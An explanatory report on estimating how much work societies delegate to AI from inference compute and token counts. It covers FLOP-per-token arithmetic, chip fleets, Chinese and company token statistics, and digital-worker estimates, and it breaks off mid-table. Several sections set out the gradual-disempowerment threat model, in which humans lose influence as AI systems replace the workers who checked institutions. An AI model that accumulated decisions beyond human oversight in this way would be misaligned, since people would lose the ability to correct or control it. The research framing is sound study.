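# Aggregate inference compute as an indicator of how much work societies delegate to AI

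## What is inference compute, and why count it to measure delegation?

Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model after training. Every chatbot answer uses some of it, as does every line of code from a programming assistant and every automated reply from a bank or an airline. Chips and electricity supply it, so the total for a company, a country or the world can in principle be counted. If people hand over more work and more decisions to AI systems, the systems have to run more, so the total might serve as a rough gauge of how much a society has delegated. The idea interests people who fear that humans could gradually lose influence over their own economies and governments, with no single event to mark the loss. There appears to be no official or agreed method for measuring delegation this way, but there are estimates of chips and of text processed, a few attempts to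 convert these into labor, and an argument for why delegation matters.

### Training a model and running it

To train a model, a developer feeds it an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output) until the predictions improve. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and usually give training compute as one total for the whole process. Inference happens afterwards, each time somebody uses the model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading contracts on AI output, describes training as a fixed cost that the developer pays once and inference as a running cost that rises with use. Total training compute therefore bears on what a model may be capable of, while total inference compute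 bears on how much people use it, and only use has an obvious connection with delegation.

Training and inference are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest. In current training methods, a model often writes many trial answers for a grading program to score, and writing them takes the same kind of computation as serving a customer. The distinction therefore has to depend on purpose. Computation counts as training if it is done to change the model, and as inference if it only uses the model, whether the user is a paying customer or an engineer at the company that built it.

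Language models handle text in tokens, units of about a word or part of one. Input tokens are what the model reads: the request, any attached documents, the conversation so far. Output tokens are what it writes, including, in many recent systems, long stretches of intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) gives the standard approximation for the computation involved:

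$$\text{FLOP} \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of tokens the model processes, including both input and output. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Some models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for them *N* counts only those parameters. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing one during inference, because the software must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change.

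### One task, from request to result

Suppose a household wants a new boiler and has three written quotes. The figures that follow are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. The model has 100 billion parameters.

In the simple case, somebody pastes the quotes into a chatbot and asks which is the best value. The model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500. By the formula, this takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 3,500, or 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Analysts express chip capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 data-center processor. One H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common for such work, so the answer takes less than a second on one chip at full speed. The household then reads the comparison, phones the firms and decides.

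The household could instead use an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. With access to the family's email, calendar and bank card, the agent opens the quotes, looks up reviews of each firm, writes to one of them about a missing warranty, picks a firm, books a date and pays the deposit. Suppose this takes 20 steps. At each step the model takes all the text accumulated so far as input and writes 250 tokens, and between steps the tools return another 750. Over the whole task, the model's inputs add up to 250,000 tokens and its outputs to 5,000. If the operator recomputed everything at each step, the task would take 5.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 73 times as much as the chatbot's answer. Operators avoid most of that computation by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If all these results are stored and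 reused, only about 22,000 tokens need processing, and the total falls to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, six times as much as the chatbot's answer.

The count for the boiler example is therefore 5,000, 22,000 or 255,000 tokens, depending on who is counting and which tokens they include. Such differences make global usage hard to estimate. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives differing definitions (output alone, or everything processed) as one reason and selective disclosure by companies as another.

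Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise carry out or make. Its degree depends on how much a person still checks and can change. In the example, the household delegated some reading to the chatbot, then delegated the choice and the spending as well when it used the agent. The choice took little compute, perhaps one sentence among thousands of tokens, and nearly all the extra compute went into errands. If the household had told the agent to ask before paying, it would have delegated much less while using almost the same amount of compute.

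### The argument from dependence

The main reason to measure delegation comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to need less human participation. They contrast this with the sudden AI takeover that earlier writing on the subject usually imagined.

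Their argument starts from the claim that states and markets serve people tolerably well partly because neither can run without people. Some human control is explicit, as when citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy, but much of it is implicit. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and clerks who dislike an order can carry it out slowly or refuse. Employers need staff, who can leave. Culture has been constrained in the same way, because ideas that made their followers unable to work or survive tended to disappear along with the followers.

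If AI systems can do the labor and the thinking more cheaply, a firm that replaces its staff gains on firms that keep theirs. Other firms then face strong pressure to follow, and competing states face similar pressure. People's implicit control weakens with every replacement. Their explicit control may weaken too, since a vote or a boycott has less effect on an institution that gets its revenue and expertise elsewhere. These effects reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, and cultural changes alter what people demand as voters and buyers. Kulveit and colleagues think the end state could be effectively irreversible.

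All of this can happen with AI that follows instructions. The summary of an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, describes humans losing control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". If an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI system that follows instructions exactly, it loses employees who might have resisted an instruction to reject valid claims. That safeguard can disappear without anyone intending to remove it.

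Critics dispute the opening claim about institutions. They point out that governments already side with wealthy citizens and organized lobbies against majorities, and that companies sell things that harm the people who buy them. In their view, corporations and bureaucracies never served people especially well, people prospered anyway, and AI continues a trend much older than computers. A version of the objection that seems more damaging is that if public understanding and institutions are already in poor shape, a society may fail to notice the decline, or notice it and do nothing.

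Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their argument requires only that institutions treat people better than they would if they did not need them. The institutions need not be just, or even good. A badly run state that lives off its workers, for example, still has to keep them alive. Older bureaucracies were also staffed by people, which limited them to what those people could think of and would agree to do, and AI removes that limit. This reply seems right about the direction of the effect, but it leaves the size open. People who already have little influence have less to lose, so the same rise in delegation would mean different things in two countries where people started with different amounts of influence.

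### The indicators they ask for

In the measurement section (6.2) of the longer version of the paper, Kulveit and colleagues propose several economic indicators: AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the scale of AI spending that no person supervises. None of these is a compute figure, and no government seems to publish any of them routinely. Each faces a practical obstacle. National accounts divide income between labor and capital, and they include whatever AI earns in capital income without reporting it separately. Counting corporate decisions would require agreement on what makes a decision major and when an AI system has "primarily" made it. Payment records show the amount and the payee, but not whether a person reviewed the payment first.

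*The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public and institutional statistics to test whether economic action is shifting toward software agents and robots. Its indicators are AI investment, AI adoption by firms, stocks of robots, the energy demand of computing, and the reallocation of labor. These are related to delegation but don't measure it directly. For example, a restaurant that uses AI to translate its menu and a retailer that lets AI set its prices both count as adopters, so the adoption rate doesn't show which kind of use is more common in a country.

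Compute looks attractive by comparison because it is a physical quantity, and counting FLOPs doesn't require anyone to judge which ones are major. Companies also have reasons to count it themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research, says the leading companies probably track compute meticulously because they must manage costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The drawback is that it takes several steps of reasoning to get from compute to anything that matters to the argument about influence.

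### The chain from chips to influence

The inferences come in a definite order. Companies install chips, and some share of the chips' work is inference. The inference processes tokens, and the tokens go toward finished tasks. The tasks replace human work or add to it. Some of them contain decisions that no person effectively makes, and people lose influence as such decisions accumulate. As far as human work, the chain is a product:

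$$W = \frac{C \times u \times s}{f \times t} \times h$$

*W* is the hours of human work replaced in a year. *C* is the number of operations the installed chips could perform in that year, *u* the fraction of this capacity actually used, *s* the share of use that is inference, *f* the FLOP per token, *t* the tokens per finished task, and *h* the hours of human work that a finished task replaces. If *C* and *t* both double, *W* does not change. Errors in the terms multiply, so even with a perfect count of chips, an uncertainty of a factor of two in each of the other five terms could make the result wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction.

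Estimating inference from a count of chips requires knowing how heavily the chips are used and for what. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes breaking down a company's compute by use, including the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference, and deployment to customers. It rates this as moderately to highly feasible, with the main difficulty being how to categorize uses. Outsiders can make estimates from company spending, but in less detail. Separating internal from external inference matters because growth in customer use may only reflect more customers, whereas a shift toward internal use could mean that a company is delegating its own research to AI.

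Inferring tokens from compute requires a known and reasonably steady number of FLOP per token, but that number does not stay steady by itself. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) illustrates this in arguing that governments should tax tokens rather than computation. Suppose a company improves its model so that writing 1,000 tokens takes half as many FLOP. The tokens displace as much economic value as before, but the tax on FLOP falls by half. An indicator in FLOP would likewise show delegation falling by half, although only the software's efficiency had changed. This is a strong reason to convert compute to tokens before drawing conclusions. The example does not show that tokens are themselves a steady measure, because it assumes that 1,000 tokens continue to do the same amount of work.

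Converting tokens into tasks requires a figure for tokens per task, which should be based on tasks the system finished. The estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) depends heavily on its figure for tokens per task. The paper takes OpenAI's capacity as about 10¹³ tokens a day and divides it by 500,000, the average output of models on benchmark runs of up to eight hours, to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of roughly ten times either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The divisor measures how much the models wrote in their runs, not whether a run accomplished what a researcher would have accomplished in a day. The estimate is for future systems of expert ability, and it assumes that these would cost about as much to run as present ones.

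A task that AI finishes replaces human work only if a person would otherwise have done it. The household in the example would have compared its quotes anyway, but it might never have looked up reviews of all three firms, in which case the agent added new work. Added and replaced work both raise the inference total, but the difference matters a great deal for the argument from dependence, because an institution that uses AI for things it never did before still needs as many people as before.

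Delegating work to AI means delegating decisions only if nobody effectively checks the result or could change it, which can't be determined from token counts. Following a machine's advice also isn't the same as losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes deference from "situational disempowerment," which depends on whether people's judgments and actions still fit their own values. A patient can follow a doctor's recommendation and still act entirely on her own values. The paper also connects individual cases to society by suggesting that important work could drift away from human values, even with people taking part in all of it, if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from those values and outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient.

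The most disputed step is the one from delegating decisions to losing influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may vanish but observes that people would go on owning capital. Unless AI systems acquire property, the income would still go to humans, though probably to rather few of them. The notes also reject the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since an AI system that reliably served human interests might decide better than people do and so increase their effective control. Their guess, made without a calculation, is that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The point about ownership is harder to dismiss, because the same level of delegation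 could go with broad prosperity or with rule by a handful of owners.

A loss of influence may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to restore it, and notes that dependence does not necessarily lead to this. It also recognizes that people can keep formal authority after losing the influence behind it. The household can cancel its agent tomorrow, but a tax office that dismissed its assessors ten years ago may find it much harder to do the same, even if the minister still signs every decision.

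People may also resist losing influence to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the organized opposition, conflict and changes of mind that have redirected earlier technologies. If he is right, high delegation at one date is weak evidence of lost influence at a later one. He also discusses the idea from economic sociology that indices and models can help bring about the conditions they are supposed to measure. A published figure for delegation could have the opposite effect by prompting opposition that keeps influence in human hands.

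## How much inference is run today, and how is that known?

Published figures suggest that AI systems worldwide were processing several hundred trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026, counting both input and output. This estimate is rough because no organization seems to collect a world total. Researchers can estimate usage from the chips that AI companies use, from the number of tokens such chips could produce, or from the totals that companies and the Chinese government announce. The results differ widely, in large part because each method counts different things.

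### Chips in use

The research organization Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much computing power five large AI developers were using at the end of 2025. It starts from any electrical capacity a developer has disclosed and fills the gaps with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents.

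| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. They count the hardware each company uses, which can differ a good deal from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Google and Meta own very large fleets but also use them for other products and, in Google's case, for cloud customers, so the estimates for their AI laboratories have wide intervals. The five estimates also exclude every Chinese developer and all businesses that run models on their own machines.

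OpenAI has disclosed more than the others. Its fleet had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the same two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so tracking only electricity would have understated the growth by a factor of nearly two.

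Only part of this is inference. Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (including training) and inference for its products, which have around one billion users. In 2024 research and development had the larger share. If each year's split also held in December, OpenAI's inference capacity grew at least 4.5-fold in 2025, from less than half of a fleet of 386,000 H100-equivalents to about 870,000. The total fleet grew by about the same factor, and inference's share of it also rose. The split may not match the definition of inference exactly, because OpenAI's staff also run finished models, for instance to write code, and it is unclear which half includes that work.

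A chip count can be used to calculate an upper limit on the number of tokens processed. If each of the 870,000 H100-equivalents performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the model has 100 billion parameters, as in the boiler example, the chips could process 4.4 billion tokens a second, or about 375 trillion a day. The limit depends on the size of the model, which OpenAI doesn't publish, and a model a third as large would triple it. No operator gets close to this limit, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

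### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The waiting has to do with the two stages of inference. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate values for each token, which the model needs whenever it refers back to that token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys and values". In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored values from memory again. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, and decode speed on how fast they move data.

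The operator in the boiler example could save most of the agent's computation by keeping this cache from one step to the next. Input tokens that a provider reuses this way are called "cached tokens". They use fewer computing resources than new tokens, but the chips still have to read the stored values during decode.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much coding assistance a given budget would buy. It assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with 80 percent of the input charged at the lower price for cached text. A request with 1,000 output tokens could then be counted as 26,000 tokens in total, 6,000 if cached text is excluded, or 1,000 if only the output is included.

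### What the world's Blackwell chips could produce

That article is mainly about capacity. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which belong to its Blackwell generation, ran the same model. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, and together they made up roughly 40 percent of the world's supply of AI computing power. The model is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because its developer publishes the parameters. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

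The chips work in racks of 72, and each rack handles many requests at once. Let *B* be the number of requests in such a batch, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Calculation and data movement can go on at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. For a rack of GB200 chips under ideal conditions, the time in milliseconds is approximately

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

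The first expression is the time for calculation, about 1 millisecond per request for reading the prompt and half a millisecond for writing the answer. The second is the time for moving data. Fetching the parameters, 500 gigabytes for each of the 1,000 output tokens, takes up nearly all of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes equally long however many requests share the rack. With 100 requests, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 requests, the two expressions are equal and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Further requests only make everyone wait longer. The same hardware can therefore produce six times as many tokens a second when more people use it at once.

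Epoch AI then adjusted the model in two ways. It allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, which speeds up decode. It also compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model that appears to have the same design. The measured runs fitted best if chips reach 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. For all the Blackwell chips together, the result depends on the length of the prompt:

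- 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, which stand for general use;
- 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, about the average for coding agents;
- 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, for long coding sessions.

Long prompts add work in both stages. During prefill the model compares each token with all those before it, so the work grows faster than the length of the text. During decode the chips must read all the values stored in the KV cache for every token of the answer. An 8,000-token prompt fills about 280 megabytes of this cache, and by the same arithmetic a 128,000-token prompt fills about 4.5 gigabytes.

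Most of the fall from 20 billion to 500 million tokens comes from counting only the output. With the short prompts, the chips process nine tokens in total for each one they write, so 20 billion output tokens correspond to 180 billion total tokens. With the longest prompts, they process 129 for each one they write, so 500 million output tokens correspond to about 65 billion. Capacity therefore falls 40-fold in output tokens but less than threefold in total tokens. If a country's users moved from chatbots to agents while its chips stayed equally busy, a count of output tokens could show inference collapsing when total tokens had fallen much less.

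The estimate is of what the chips could do, assuming that all of them are available for inference. It treats each request as a single exchange and so doesn't count cached tokens, which probably makes the figure for agents too low. Kimi K2.6 may also be a poor stand-in for the models that people pay most for. Epoch AI guesses from prices that it is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length. The world's total computing power has been growing at that rate and its memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. This projection counts only hardware growth, so better software and smaller models of equal ability would raise the number of tokens further.

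### What companies have reported

Google has said it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its platforms, or about 104 trillion a day. Epoch AI, which cites the statement, thinks this very likely covers both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens a second. Much of the volume probably comes from the AI summaries in Google Search, which are weak evidence of people's willingness to delegate work to AI because they appear whether or not the person searching wanted one.

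Epoch AI quotes an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers worldwide. That is about 440 trillion a day, or four times Google's volume. Both Google's total and the world estimate have been growing around tenfold a year.

Some companies' internal use is also known. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is 2 trillion a day, or more than 20 million per employee. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI extrapolated from these two cases to the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47 percent of whom use AI daily. If all the daily users behaved like staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 10 and 350 trillion output tokens a day. The range is so wide partly because the upper end assumes that every engineer reaches Apple's spending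 limit and uses a cheap model. Companies known for heavy use are also unlikely to be representative of ordinary employers.

### China's official series

China appears to be the only country whose government announces national token use. The figures come mainly from the National Data Administration, the agency for data policy, and most were presented by its head, Liu Liehong. Daily use was 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024. It was just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025, according to the Fujian provincial government, and more than 30 trillion by the end of June, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. It reached 100 trillion by the end of 2025. *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) gives an average of more than 140 trillion for March 2026, 1,400 times the level of early 2024.

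A newer figure of more than 500 trillion tokens a day, as of June 2026, has a less certain origin. It appeared in late August in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that names no collecting agency. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reproduces that report. *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), a People's Daily article on an industry ministry plan, repeated the figure in September, also without identifying who collected it. At a National Bureau of Statistics (2026) press conference in July, an official spoke of several hundred trillion a day, which gives some support for the order of magnitude.

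The Chinese term translates as "token call volume". The statistic counts tokens, so a single request can add thousands. There seems to be no published official definition, but the total probably includes both input and output. Wei (2026), in *陸定調「Token」翻譯名「詞元」 截至3月日均詞元調用量已超140兆*, explains that models break both the user's input and their own output into tokens, which suggests that both are counted, but this is a journalist's explanation. TechNode describes the 500 trillion as a measure of total processing by models, and mentions that agents repeatedly reread their context. Liu has called the token a "settlement unit" between suppliers and customers, and billing systems normally record both input and output. It is much harder to guess whether the total also includes cached tokens, a company's internal use, use by foreign customers of Chinese models, or open-weight models that a business runs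 on its own machines.

It is only partly clear how the National Data Administration collects its numbers. It published a total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025 in its annual survey of China's data resources. The survey's rules, set out in the administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), are based on China's Statistics Law, which requires respondents to answer truthfully, completely and on time. Government bodies, national laboratories, centrally owned state companies and some banks must take part. So must technology firms that earn at least 20 million yuan a year from their main business and spend at least 10 percent of that on developing data technology, and firms in other industries that earn at least 100 million yuan a year and have their own data center or private cloud. The survey excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Respondents report by 28 February for the previous calendar year. The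 survey for 2024 received 14,400 valid responses from nearly every sector of the economy and included AI questions for the first time, according to the National Data Resources Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*.

The forms in those rules have lines for computing capacity, the number of large models and how often people use them each week, but not for tokens. The administration may have added a line for tokens in the 2025 survey, or it may have asked the large model companies separately. Either way, the daily figures must have another source, because a yearly survey couldn't have produced a March average that Liu announced before the end of March. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) attributes the daily averages to "separate data" from the administration, but Liu and Liu's *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (2026) gives the daily figures for the start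 and end of 2025 as findings of the survey report. Zhang's *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (2026) noted in March that no independent data was immediately available to verify the official figures.

### Two gaps in the Chinese figures

Even without independent data, the figures can be checked against each other, and those for 2025 disagree. The annual total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens works out at about 58 trillion a day. The daily figures were about 1 trillion in January, 30 trillion at the end of June and 100 trillion in December. If daily use grew in a straight line between these points, it averaged 15.5 trillion in the first half of the year and 65 trillion in the second, or about 40 trillion over the whole year. The annual total implies a daily average more than 40 percent higher. Officials described the growth as exponential, which widens the gap, because steady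 exponential growth between the same points gives a lower average of about 33 trillion.

Rounding explains little of this discrepancy. The January and June figures were minimums ("just over 1 trillion", "more than 30 trillion"), but for steady linear growth between the reported figures to give the right total, use at the end of June would have to have been about 65 trillion a day, more than double the figure Liu announced. Uneven growth doesn't easily explain it either. If the first half of the year averaged 15.5 trillion a day, the second half must have averaged about 100 trillion. Use would have had to jump to its December level at the beginning of July and stay there, or rise above that level and fall back.

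It seems more likely that the annual total and the daily figures cover different things. The survey reaches thousands of organizations, some with their own data centers, so it could include private use that the daily figures miss. It could also count some tokens twice. If a bank buys answers from a model company, both might report the same tokens. Counting cached tokens differently would also be enough to explain the gap, since they can make up a large part of the input.

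The Fujian provincial government also reports that China used 199.48 exabytes of data for AI training and inference in 2025, including 101.34 for inference, but this statistic doesn't help to measure how much inference is run. Dividing the inference data by 21.1 quadrillion tokens gives about 4,800 bytes per token. A token of text takes up only a few bytes, so most of the data must be something else, probably images, video and sensor data. Inference's share of the data, just over half, resembles OpenAI's split only by coincidence, since one figure measures data and the other computing power.

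The second gap concerns ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The state broadcaster CGTN, citing industry data, puts daily use of ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao at more than 120 trillion tokens in March 2026. This is more than Google reported for all its platforms. It is also about 86 percent of the official 140 trillion for all of China, which would leave about 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and everyone else. Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that Doubao is China's most popular AI app, but the other companies also have large products, and startups widely use Alibaba's open-weight models.

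The two numbers may have different scopes. ByteDance's could include its internal use, customers abroad, or all the products that run on its Doubao models, while the national figure might count only commercial services within China. Timing could also matter a little, because the "industry data" might give the level on a late or busy day in March, while the official figure is an average for the month to date. One figure may also include cached tokens that the other excludes.

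Both gaps would make sense if the official daily figures, at least up to March 2026, covered only part of China's inference. This is a conjecture, but it affects how to interpret the latest figure. The reported daily total rose from 140 trillion tokens in March to 500 trillion in June, more than 3.5-fold in about three months, after growing by 40 percent in the previous three. Agents may have caused a real surge, but a wider definition in June would also produce a jump. According to China City News (2026), an Alibaba Cloud executive told a conference that in February tokens used automatically by agents had overtaken those used directly by people. If the true level in March was about 40 percent above the official figure, as it was in 2025, it was about 200 trillion, and use grew 2.5-fold by June. Until the agency behind the June figure describes its coverage, the increase since March is weak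 evidence of a change in behavior.

### The figures in one unit

The table converts the figures to trillions of tokens a day. "Probably" marks an inference from how a source describes its figure.

| Figure | Trillion tokens a day | Input counted? | Output counted? | Cached tokens counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips at full speed, 100-billion-parameter model (ceiling) | 375 | Yes | Yes | No |
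| Blackwell capacity, 8,000-token prompts | 1,730 | No | Yes | No |
| Blackwell capacity, 25,000-token prompts | 520 | No | Yes | No |
| Blackwell capacity, 128,000-token prompts | 43 | No | Yes | No |
| World's software engineers, extrapolated | 10–350 | No | Yes | No |
| Google, all platforms, by May 2026 | 104 | Very likely | Yes | Not stated |
| Meta's employees, one month | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
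| World, Exponential View | 440 | Probably | Yes | Not stated |
| China, early 2024 | 0.1 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| China, start of 2025 | Just over 1 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| China, end of June 2025 | Over 30 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| China, end of 2025 | 100 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| China, 2025 average from annual total | 58 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
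| China, March 2026 | Over 140 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| China, June 2026 | Over 500 | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| Doubao, March 2026 | Over 120 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

China's figure for June 2026 is higher than Exponential View's figure for the entire world. Both can be correct if the world estimate refers to an earlier quarter. At tenfold growth a year, the world estimate of 440 trillion would rise to about 780 trillion in three months, and China would account for nearly two-thirds of that. This is a surprisingly large share for a country with limited access to the most advanced chips, though many Chinese models are small and need little compute to run.

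The token and chip estimates disagree by a larger margin. Counting input tokens, as the world estimate does, the Blackwell chips could process about 15,600 trillion tokens a day with short prompts and 5,600 trillion with the longest ones. Reported use is between a thirteenth and a thirty-fifth of that, and the comparison leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Taken literally, these figures would mean that nearly all the chips are idle. Yet Epoch AI thinks a shortage of capacity is near or has already begun, and points out that Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

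Most of the apparent slack is therefore probably not real. If other developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, about half of it goes to research and training. The models behind popular services may need several times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6. Providers have to keep enough chips ready for the busiest hour, and some of the chips Nvidia had sold by December presumably still lacked a building or a power supply. Images and video also take up capacity, and a count of text tokens may leave them out. The world estimate may also miss a good deal of use inside companies. No public data shows how much each of these factors contributes, so an estimate of tokens from the number of chips, or the reverse, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

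## How is a volume of computation converted into an amount of work?

Even an exact count of tokens would not show how much work the tokens did. To convert one into the other, analysts estimate how many tokens an AI system needs to do what a person does in a working day, and divide the total by that number:

$$N = \frac{T}{D}$$

The number of digital worker equivalents, *N*, is *T* / *D*, where *T* is the number of tokens produced in a day and *D* is the number needed to match one person's working day. *N* estimates how many people's working time would match the work AI does, on tasks AI can do. For example, if a company's models produce a billion tokens a day and matching one person's working day takes 2 million, *N* is 500.

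The usual way to find *D* is to measure the tokens a system uses on a task that takes a person an hour and multiply by eight. The result counts added work as well as replaced work. *D* should include the tokens used in failed attempts. If a system succeeds half the time and its failures use as many tokens as its successes, it needs twice as many tokens per finished task, and *N* falls by half.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

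*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) applies this formula to OpenAI and GPT-5, its leading model at the time. The article was written for Epoch AI as part of an inquiry into explosive economic growth. The number of AI chips can double in a year, much faster than the human population can grow, so AI that fully substituted for workers could make the workforce, and therefore the economy, grow many times faster than today.

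Epoch AI estimated *T* in two ways, one of which starts from hardware. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 percent of them, or roughly 480,000, for inference. At a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits, makes them at least twice as fast, but Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5 to 30 percent of full speed when serving users. It chose an estimate of about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It also estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which requires 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounded to 10 to 100 trillion.

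The other way starts from the number of messages. ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, they would have sent about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message accounts for 4,000 tokens, the total is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI adds 25% for the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and gets 20 trillion.

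Epoch AI probably allowed too little for API traffic. Three days after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference that the API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*), and OpenAI (2025) published the same figure. That is 8.6 trillion tokens a day, more than twice the 4 trillion Epoch AI had allowed, and would raise the total to about 25 trillion. The correction is modest by the standards of the rest of the calculation.

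Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimated *D* in two ways. One uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because people think much more than they speak or write. Over eight hours, this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers. The weakness of this estimate is its assumption that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. It may need many more on other work.

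The second estimate of *D* uses software tasks from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people. This method seems better because it measures the tokens a model used on actual tasks, but it covers only software tasks.

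Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks and implies that a working day takes about 2.7 million tokens. The number in the article's subtitle is "tens of millions", which is several times the median but well within the interval.

### What moves the answer most

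The result depends most on the number of tokens in a working day. The table gives the range for each main input and how much the result changes across that range if the other inputs stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total hardware | 0.8–1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75-fold |
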